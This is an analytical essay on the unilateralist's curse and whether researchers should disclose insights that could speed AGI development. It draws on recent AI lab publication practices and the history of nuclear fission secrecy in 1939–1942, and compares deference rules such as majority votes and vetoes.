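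Several companies released their own reasoning models within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates very roughly that it took a tenth as much computing power to train as o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models with open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The gap that o1 opened lasted 8.5 months, until an improved version of R1 closed it. In the next period, when models mainly improved at working as agents, open models took 4.8 months to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to overtake OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

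These figures measure how soon other developers achieved similar scores, which is not quite the same as how soon they copied a method. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which gives them far more information than a hint would. Some open models may also do better on tests than in ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to an open model that outscored it.

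It is also hard to know how long rivals would have taken without o1. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer, so rivals already had the idea. By releasing o1, OpenAI showed them that this idea, out of their many, deserved more money. Some observers think OpenAI had kept the method secret surprisingly well until then. Journalists had written about the project, but rumours apparently convinced competitors much less than a product they could try.

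The same thing happens outside language models. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, fairly closely within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. It compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it was possible.

It argues, however, that copying probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Developers also have to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough. The leaders also copy good ideas from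 smaller companies.

A hint about a successful method seems likely to save a capable rival months, and perhaps much more if few people believe in the idea. The hint probably won't put the rival ahead, but it could still make a race more dangerous by leaving the leader less time for safety testing.

### What laboratories withhold and reveal

Google DeepMind has become much more careful about publishing research that could help its rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months. Slashdot's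 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017.

The reported motive was commercial, but the delay could affect a race in the same way as one motivated by safety. Six months is a long delay when rivals can match a new ability in five to nine months. But if Google releases a product that uses the method, rivals learn at once that it works, and the delay hides only the details. The experience with GPT-3 suggests that the richest competitors may need those details least. The delay probably holds back universities and small companies more, which is roughly the complaint of the start-up chief executive in The Next Web's headline.

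According to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. The review cites Bostrom (2017) and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) for the view that open publication can increase the risks from advanced AI both directly and indirectly. Wasil and colleagues see a reason for a company to wait when it isn't sure whether to publish, because nobody can undo publication. They also think that publishing a new method to everyone favours the developers who will take the fewest precautions in using it. However, withholding work prevents outside researchers from finding flaws in it.

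A disclosure from December 2026 shows how much a company can say about its progress without naming a method. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and proposed that companies use it to set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). "Labs rarely share this kind of data", he wrote.

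Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point that day, explaining that more efficient training can produce a better model with the same computing power or less, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, less than outsiders had usually assumed.

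This doesn't eliminate any of the 50 ideas, but it tells a developer that some of them are very good and that he may not need many more chips to benefit from them. He would have heard about it within hours, when the Chinese site 凤凰网 carried *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article also drew attention to three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts. The latest, from November, was significantly better than anything the company had released. Competitors therefore learned more about the size of Anthropic's lead than about the methods behind it.

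The figures are also useful to people who want to slow AI down. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that this assumption might already be failing. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have needed more than 10^26 calculations. Officials about to set a legal limit on computing power need to know which is right, and Anthropic could tell them without revealing any of its algorithms.

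## When one disclosure undoes the restraint of others

When several people hold the same information, one who discloses it may undo the restraint of all the others. How often that happens depends on what that person says and who is listening. Anthropic could publish its training figures without undoing anyone else's restraint, because nobody else had them.

### Five conditions

One person's disclosure is enough to undo everyone else's silence if:

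1. Listeners can use the message without further detail.
2. They believe the speaker.
3. The people who could act on it hear it.
4. Nobody can reverse the effect.
5. Nobody else would soon have said the same thing.

Claims about AGI often fail at least one of these conditions. The claim that AI systems still lack memory gives a direction, but it doesn't rule out any of a developer's 50 ideas for providing memory. A forecast that AGI is two years away needs no further detail, because a competitor can hurry without knowing how AGI will work. But the competitor may not believe one more prediction from a company leader, and can't tell whether an anonymous source is an engineer or a prankster.

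A public message can also fail to reach the people who matter. A research director who could use an idea may never see the forum post that describes it, and a minister may hear of a forecast only from an adviser who thinks it is nonsense.

Forecasts are easier to retract than methods. Altman could deny the rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, but a company that has learned how to train a better model keeps that knowledge even if the disclosure is retracted.

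Keeping an idea secret does little good if others are likely to reveal it soon. Suppose one other group has the same idea and a 10% chance of publishing it in any given month. A researcher who keeps quiet then delays publication by about 10 months on average. If ten such groups have the idea and decide independently, she delays it by only about a month and a half.

### One voice or several

The formula for the curse assumes that a single act is enough to produce the outcome, which fits the case of a scientist who posts a recipe. But attention often builds up over many statements, and a listener who ignores the first may take notice after the third.

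In the earlier example, each of the ten researchers has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. The chance of harm is 82% if one disclosure is enough to cause it, but only about 20% if it takes three.

| Voices needed | Chance of harm with 10 researchers | Chance of harm with 30 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 99% |
| 2 | 49% | 96% |
| 3 | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | 1% | 53% |

So if an idea does harm only after several people say it, small groups are well protected but large ones are not. Thousands of people discuss AGI in public. If 16% of them are inclined to say something harmful, enough of them will say it to cause the harm, even if that takes dozens of people.

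Harm can also build up gradually, without a threshold. If each of ten statements did a tenth of the harm, the researchers would on average cause 16% of it. The average would be the same if one of them decided for everybody, so there would be no curse. The curse arises to the extent that the first few statements do most of the harm.

None of this excuses the individual researcher. If one disclosure is enough to cause a disaster, her decision to speak changes the outcome only when the other nine stay silent, which happens 21% of the time. If three are needed, it changes the outcome when exactly two of the others speak, which happens 27% of the time. She is less likely to be part of a disaster when three are needed, but her decision is slightly more likely to determine whether one happens.

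The calculation also assumes the researchers decide separately. In practice, people who hear a secret discussed in public see less reason to keep it. Suppose once one researcher has spoken, those still silent think again, and each now has a 32% chance of speaking instead of 16%. The chance that at least three speak rises from 20% to 75%, which is nearly as bad as if one disclosure had been enough.

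Leaked training code, a paper that fully describes a tested method, and a product that shows a method works all resemble the case where one disclosure is enough. OpenAI's o1 was such a product for rivals whom rumours had not convinced. General forecasts, and praise for a research direction from people with no results, are more like the case where several disclosures are needed. An insider's test results fall somewhere between, because one engineer may convince officials who know her, while outsiders wait for a colleague to confirm what she said.

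### Szilard's appeal for silence

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, and historians have since reconstructed their correspondence. The central figure was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle strikes an atom and makes it release two more, which strike other atoms, and so on, releasing enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the main historical study of the episode, they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

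In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission. Even if one person keeps an idea secret for years, somebody else's discovery can make it obvious to others.

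Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each split released, since it needs more than one. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep fission work secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while he thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

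On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that perhaps scientists should stop publishing on the subject. But he presented the letter as background to a telegram that he might send later, if anyone agreed on anything. Two days afterwards Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission and saying nothing about secrecy. The French had therefore learned that they had a competitor, and no telegram came. "We simply published," Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled. Their first note, in mid-March, showed that fission does release neutrons. (Weart dates it to the 16th and Ord to the 18th.)

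Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing in their experiments at Columbia University, and their groups had just sent papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French note, he concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the important figure, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished.

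On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf sent the French a proper proposal. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that whoever was first got credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group working on fission in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. By early April, Weart writes, the main thing missing was French consent.

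### Why the French published

Joliot and his colleagues were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was. But they expected a bomb to take many years, if anyone could build one at all, and thought nuclear power stations would come much sooner. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, made from tons of natural uranium. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.

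They also had more self-interested reasons. If they kept quiet and someone else published, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

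The French also thought the secret was already out, which was partly a mistake. In February an American news agency, Science Service, had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These neutrons appeared some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. In March the agency wrongly said the French result confirmed that work. Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the difference between the two results, and Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

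So the French weren't the impartial judges the model assumes. They did underestimate the danger, but they also stood to gain, and they believed their silence would achieve nothing.

### What the paper set off

The French sent their estimate to *Nature* on 7 April 1939, and the journal published it on 22 April. Their figure was between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look somewhat easier than it is. The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and published as well.

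In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, three physicists wrote to the authorities in two separate letters. Plokhy reports in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that one of them, Paul Harteck, advised that the first country to use the new explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage". On 29 April, a week after the paper appeared, German scientists met to set up what became known as the Uranium Club.

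The paper satisfied most of the five conditions. It gave a number that physicists could use, it came from a famous laboratory, scientists in every important country read *Nature*, and publication could not be undone. It is less clear whether somebody else would soon have published the same thing. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* credits Georgy Flerov and a colleague with a Soviet measurement of the number of neutrons. But Weart found that when the French did their first experiment, only the Columbia physicists were attempting anything similar, and they had been ready to wait. The pact would have needed to last only a little over four months, because scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld their fission research anyway after the war began in September.

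How much harm the paper did is less clear. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That may be too strong, because the German project had little government support until the army took it over on 1 September, the day the war started. Grace also found that Szilard's wider efforts probably slowed the Germans, but that this may not have mattered because they ended up far behind for unrelated reasons.

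The Soviet programme may have had a different trigger. On 5 May 1940, William Laurence reported on the front page of the *New York Times* about uranium research at Columbia, and claimed that Germany had ordered all its scientists in the field to work on nothing else. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the article to his father, an eminent mineralogist in the Soviet Union. His father urged the Academy of Sciences to look for uranium, and by the end of July it had set up a commission. Carnegie Corporation (1995) also traces Soviet awareness of the American and German programmes to this article. Soviet physicists had been publishing on chain reactions since 1939, so they and their superiors mainly learned from the article that others were taking the subject seriously. This makes it a good example of an attention hazard, which Laurence created even though he was worried about a Nazi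 bomb.

Newspapers had speculated about atomic energy for decades before this, without any government starting a programme. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) shows that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge by 1939, but physicists assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. Nearly forty years of vague talk had less effect than one measurement, and in general many people repeating a guess may never have as much effect as one person reporting a result.

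### Holding papers back

American physicists could still publish freely, because their country was neutral. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper calculating that a nuclear reactor would probably work. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but their patron at Columbia, George Pegram, eventually sided with Szilard.

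Withholding Fermi's figure for carbon was probably the most valuable act of secrecy in the episode. German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Plokhy instead says the Germans chose heavy water because Werner Heisenberg, who led the theoretical work, couldn't get pure graphite. But if the Germans had known that carbon worked, they would have had a strong reason to find some.

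In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in California. They had carried out the first step of Turner's route but had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

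According to Ord, Soviet scientists discovered that letter only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium, so it did not undo Turner's restraint there, even though the curse predicts that it would. Withholding Turner's paper may not have kept the idea from Germany for long, because in 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker thought of making a new element in a reactor anyway. A useful result is much less likely to go unnoticed in a journal today, because developers can have AI systems read every new paper.

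The letter did help to settle the argument over secrecy. That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee passed harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government. When Glenn Seaborg's group sent the *Physical Review* two letters about plutonium, the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference.

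Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, partly because he had an official position and offered authors a way to keep credit for their work. The bigger difference was that by then the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

### What Flerov noticed

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, then in the Soviet forces, looked for new papers on fission in foreign journals and found none. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounts in The New York Review of Books (1995). According to the Linda Hall Library, Flerov also found nothing from Britain or Germany, and drew the same conclusion about the Germans. Ord writes that Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that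 prominent names were vanishing from the journals. That seems very early, because Breit's committee began work only in June of that year.

Flerov's inference, the standard example of silence that gives a secret away, may have changed very little. Peierls doubts that Flerov's letter to Stalin would have been enough by itself, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it.

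In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and would take two or three years. The report was detailed and accurate, and the Soviet government could have acted on it, but did not. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project only on 28 September 1942, after intelligence about German work had arrived by another route, according to *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). This disclosure was not enough on its own, despite its evidence, because Beria distrusted it.

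The British report also comes closest in this history to a proximity claim. Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that the Kremlin took more interest in its own nuclear scientists once secret reports suggested otherwise. The reports brought the expected date forward and revealed that rivals were working towards a bomb.

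But the project stayed small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, which proved that the bomb worked in a way nobody could mistake for a trap. Holloway estimates that the project had at most about a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951 it had more than 600,000, many of them mining uranium.

A few days after Hiroshima, the American government released an official report on the atomic bomb project that left out certain secrets. The first version accidentally included a sentence about one of them, a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the government cut it from the second. Ord writes that Soviet scientists compared the two versions line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important, which they might not have realized if the sentence had stayed in.

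### Rotblat and the hydrogen bomb

Bostrom and colleagues credit Joseph Rotblat with single-handedly starting Britain's bomb project, but other accounts suggest he was much less decisive. He had already confided in a Warsaw colleague named Wertenstein before the war, according to CERN Courier, and he repeated the argument to James Chadwick in Liverpool. The US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, says he decided to speak in November 1939. By then Thomson had been experimenting with uranium for months. The British committee that found a bomb feasible grew out of a memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch, who calculated in early 1940 that a bomb would need only a small amount of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Rotblat may have sped up the project, but others were about to say the same thing, so his story is a poor example of one person's disclosure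 undoing the restraint of others.

The hydrogen bomb is a closer example. In the late 1970s staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how it works and published the result. They argued that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite, and they thought this harm outweighed the danger of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and that each had chosen not to reveal it. By Ord's dates five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. Either way, the magazine published what a handful of governments had kept secret for years.

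The governments' restraint was worth less than it seems, because if outsiders could work out the mechanism, a determined state probably could too. The Soviet Union already had. Its designers reached their version of the key idea in early 1954, about three years after the Americans (Holloway, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, 1996). A spy, Klaus Fuchs, had given them one of its main ingredients in the 1940s, but neither they nor the Americans who later made it work understood its significance at the time, so the hint was no use to the Soviets for years.

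The magazine's readers also needed a working fission bomb, special fuel and a large staff to use what it published. Bostrom and colleagues don't name any country that benefited. An outsider who worked out and published a leading laboratory's training method would be in a similar position to the magazine, except that several companies already have the chips and staff to try the method.

### More people, and more money

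Szilard's plan needed the agreement of perhaps half a dozen laboratories and a few journals. He could reach most of the people who mattered by letter, telegram or train, and one editor handled nearly every important American physics paper. No editor has that role in AGI research, because researchers post papers online themselves. The open letter of July 2026 alone had more than a thousand signatories, any of whom could also have published something harmful. Ord expects new technologies to be developed by more companies, and perhaps open academic efforts, instead of competing national programmes.

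When more people are able to disclose an insight, it is more likely that someone will and less likely that it will matter who does. In 1939, one refusal to withhold results nearly ended secrecy because so few groups could do the experiment. Twenty companies and universities might each soon find the same AI method, so one group's decision to disclose it would probably matter less.

Commercial motives existed in 1939 too. The French wanted money for nuclear power, and British physicists had suspected Szilard of patenting his ideas to get rich. But the sums were small and the main reward for publishing was credit, which Breit could preserve by putting the original date on a withheld paper. Szilard even suggested paying young physicists extra for keeping quiet. Compensating an AI company for holding back a product worth billions of dollars would be expensive, and once the product is on sale,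 rivals can see what it does. On the other hand, because companies already hide methods for profit, a modern Flerov who found no papers on a promising method couldn't tell whether its inventors thought it dangerous or merely valuable.

The war may have been the strongest reason for silence. American physicists wanted to keep their results from Nazi Germany, and most of them had no wish to work for it. Rival AI companies, by contrast, may be in the same city and employ former colleagues. The German threat also turned out to be smaller than it looked in 1940, since the German project never came close to a bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares Szilard's situation with AGI, recommends finding out whether rivals are racing before acting as though they are. Publicly disclosing what rivals are doing may help answer that question, but it may also start a race.

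Secrets would probably leak in any case. Ord guesses that even a company as well guarded as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to spies within two months to two years. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but its scientists needed until August 1949 to test one because they first had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival AI company that already has the chips and data could use a stolen or published method within months.

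## Rules of deference and what they can fix

In 1940 American physicists let Gregory Breit's committee decide whether they could publish their work on fission, even when they would have decided differently. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle that would often call for similar restraint, and several rules for applying it.

### The principle of conformity

The principle of conformity applies to anyone who wants what is best for the world and can bring about or block an outcome alone. Under this principle, she should do so less often, by just enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone in her position did the same. In the spoiler case, this means blocking things less often.

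Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. People can share their evidence and deliberate until they agree. Each person can adjust her own estimate to allow for the chance that she is the most optimistic. Or each can keep her own opinion but let the group decide what to do ("comply in action, defy in thought").

The natural first step is to deliberate together, but people often still disagree after they have heard all the facts that are easy to share. They also can't deliberate if they can't find each other. And when the decision is whether to disclose something, telling the others may be the act in dispute.

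People can adjust their own estimates without contacting each other, just as they can raise their threshold for publishing, but few can do the calculation. In theory, they should end up agreeing anyway. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. If both know each other's probability for a claim, both know that they both know this, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Real people start from different beliefs, so two researchers who still disagree about publishing after a long conversation may both be reasonable.

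People who defer in action can keep their own opinions, but this takes more self-control. A researcher who is sure that her paper would help the world has to leave it unpublished if the group opposes publishing it. She could accept this under many moral theories. A rule consequentialist, who thinks the right rules are those that would do the most good if people generally accepted them, could see deference as a duty. Someone else could treat it as a guideline that helps her do good more reliably.

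### How the rules perform in a group of five

The simplest deference norm lets one arbitrary member decide for the whole group. In the paper's example, the tallest member publishes if she thinks it worthwhile, and the others stay silent. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but under this rule a group of five makes only as many mistakes as one person. The rule doesn't protect against the tallest member's own errors, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is very unlikely to be adopted.

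Another rule is to defer to existing laws, customs and institutions, provided that the bias would disappear if everyone did so. One advantage is that many people already accept them. Those able to act can also hold a majority vote, abide by the result, and encourage others to do the same. If they can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and act only if she thinks it would pass.

The table compares some of these rules for five people, with the same bell-curve errors as before. The last column is based on equal numbers of good and bad ideas.

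| Rule | Harmful idea (V* = −1) gets out | Good idea (V* = +1) stays secret | Average benefit per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on her own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Everyone uses the best threshold | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| All five pool their estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Someone who knows the true value decides | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

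A vote does almost as well as pooling the estimates, although each member reveals only a yes or a no. Larger groups do better, and in the earlier example a majority vote of 15 people erred less than 2% of the time. But these results depend on the members' errors being independent. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, a majority of five releases the harmful idea 11% of the time instead of 3%.

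The imagined vote isn't in the table because its performance depends on how well people can guess each other's opinions. If they guess perfectly, it works as well as a real vote. But a researcher who knows only her own favourable estimate will infer that the idea is probably good, and that most of the others probably have favourable estimates too. She expects the vote to favour publication, so she publishes, as she would have without the rule, and the harmful idea still gets out 58% of the time. As Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, imagining a vote helps only people who have some reason to think they are more optimistic than most.

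Deferring to institutions has no score of its own either, since it works as well as the institution does.

### Trying the rules on an AGI insight

Consulting colleagues can make a harmful disclosure more likely. Suppose that only one researcher has thought of an inexpensive way to give AI models a lasting memory, and that publishing it would do harm (V* = −1). If she decides alone, she has a 16% chance of publishing. If she asks nine colleagues and all ten abide by a majority vote, the chance of publication falls below 1%. But if one colleague ignores the result, the chance returns to 16%, and if two do, it rises to 29%. Consulting all nine therefore reduces the risk only if she can trust every one of them to abide by the vote.

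She can tell them less. For example, she could ask whether they would publish a method that halved the cost of training, without explaining how it works. They would still learn that such a method may exist, and they couldn't judge how easily others would find it.

People who discover security flaws have more experience with this problem. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) discusses flaws in the software that companies use to stop customers from ordering dangerous DNA. Millett calls reporting such a flaw a classic case of the unilateralist's curse. He recommends telling those who need to know, such as the software's makers and biosecurity officials, instead of choosing between silence and full publication. In computer security, the discoverer often tells the maker and sets a deadline for publication. The US cybersecurity agency may publish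 after 45 days even if nobody has fixed the flaw. Millett doubts that a deadline makes sense for a biological flaw that may be impossible to fix.

A researcher with an AGI insight has the same difficulty, because no patch can protect against a better training method. She also has no obvious maker to tell. The people best able to assess her idea work for AI companies, which would probably use it.

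If several researchers have the idea, they first have to identify each other, because the tallest can't know that she is the tallest without knowing who the others are. Ten strangers could approximate the rule with a lottery that independently gives each a one-in-ten chance to follow her own judgment, but they would all have to know that there were ten of them. A harmful idea would then get out only 15% of the time, but a good one (V* = +1) would stay secret 42% of the time, because often nobody would win the lottery or the winner would misjudge the idea.

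A researcher who can't find the others with the same idea can still defer to an institution, such as her employer's publication review. This removes the curse inside the company, but each company still decides separately. If ten companies have the idea and each one's review has a 16% chance of wrongly approving it, there is an 82% chance that at least one releases it, the same as for ten individuals with that error rate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws have the same weakness, since the most permissive country decides for the rest.

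The imagined vote may be the most practical rule for her, if she has some evidence of what others think. The open letter of July 2026 shows that over a thousand people at AI companies were worried about automating AI research. She could reasonably guess that many of them would oppose publishing a method that speeds it up. But they didn't say what they thought about publication, and many of their colleagues never signed.

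### Who should vote

If only people who are able to disclose an idea can vote, the voters are often fairly easy to identify, although this is hard with an AGI insight. But the restriction may skew the result, because it excludes people who thought the whole line of work was dangerous and so never took it up, leaving voters who had fewer doubts to begin with. A researcher who refused to work on making AI more capable, for instance, would have no vote on whether to publish a method that does so.

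Bostrom and colleagues suggest the vote might include everyone competent to judge the question. With AGI, it is unclear who that is. Engineers who can tell whether a method works may know little about how governments or competitors would react to it, and people who study those reactions may not understand the method.

There is also a moral argument for giving everyone affected a say. Suppose two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of others who would bear the consequences are opposed. Letting the three decide seems wrong. But the public can't vote on whether to keep an idea secret without learning that it exists. Voters could at most choose a policy in advance, through laws about which kinds of research companies must report and to whom.

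Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should get to vote. Until people settle that, the voting rule is less definite than it looks, because the same idea could win a vote among developers and lose badly among everyone else.

### People who ignore the rule

The calculations above assume that everyone complies. If five of the ten researchers ignore the rule, the chance that at least one of them discloses a harmful idea (V* = −1) is still 58%, compared with 82% if nobody follows it. Persuading the first five people therefore reduces the risk by 24 percentage points, much less than half of what full compliance could achieve. Persuading the other five could remove nearly all of the remaining risk.

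The last five will probably be the hardest to persuade. Agreeing to keep quiet is a sacrifice for people who are eager to publish, but not for people who already think the idea is dangerous. So the people who reject the rule may well be more than 16% likely to publish. Rivals can also refuse because they doubt that everyone else will comply, as the French physicists did in 1939.

One possible incentive is to exclude from the vote anyone who won't promise to abide by the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. It seems unfair to let that nation influence the others without accepting the same limits. But an AI company that already intends to publish may not care about losing its vote.

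### When any colleague can say no

If people can't agree on which insights are dangerous, a more cautious rule is to defer to whoever is most worried. Thane Ruthenis proposes a limited version in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, an essay on LessWrong. An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if widely known. The main example is insights into how to make AI more capable.

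Researchers who worry about AI have very different theories of the danger, so a discovery that alarms one often seems trivial or absurd to another. Ruthenis argues that if they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either they will leak the truly dangerous ideas too, or they will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them. So a person who hears an idea from a colleague who thinks it dangerous should not pass it on, even if she thinks the colleague is wrong. She is free to discuss it if she already knew it or later discovers it herself. Without that exception, anyone could bar her from discussing something she already knew by telling her it was dangerous.

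This rule solves part of the consultation problem. The researcher with the memory idea could ask nine colleagues for advice without adding nine people who might publish it. But the rule doesn't bind researchers who had the idea independently, so it doesn't stop the original ten from publishing it.

The rule also has a loophole, which Ruthenis points out. Someone who has heard an idea may gradually move towards it in her own work, rediscover it, and sincerely believe that she would have found it anyway. One reply to the essay suggests that she should have to stay silent only for as long as she would have taken to have the idea on her own, such as a week. The same reply applies this to being reminded of something she already knew but wouldn't have thought about so soon, which would extend the rule to attention hazards. However, nobody can measure such delays accurately, and a person who wants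 to publish will tend to think she was about to have the idea.

Another reader took Ruthenis to mean a much stronger rule, that nobody may repeat an idea if any researcher considers it dangerous. The reader called this a terrible policy because some people think almost everything is dangerous. Ruthenis replied that the reader had misunderstood, but the stronger rule is still worth examining because cautious communities could easily adopt it without meaning to.

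Under the stronger rule, everyone has a veto, which creates the spoiler case. With ten veto holders, there is an 82% chance that at least one mistakenly blocks a disclosure worth +1. A disclosure worth −1 gets out only about once in 100 million cases. If good and bad ideas are equally common, the average benefit per idea is 0.14, exactly the same as when any one of the ten can publish, but the group now publishes too little instead of too much.

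That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for a method that would greatly speed up a race. It makes much less sense for a warning that AGI is near, since the most nervous of ten people could keep governments from hearing it. Requiring several objections would be a sensible compromise. If three of the ten had to object to block a disclosure, the good one would be blocked only 20% of the time, and the harmful one would still be made public less than once in 10,000 cases.

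Davis (2020) makes the general point in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If several people read forum posts before publication and any one of them can reject a post, the strictest reader decides for the whole forum, just as the most eager author does if nobody checks. The readers can avoid this problem by voting. Davis also suspected that people sometimes invoked the curse to justify censorship that really protected some group's power.

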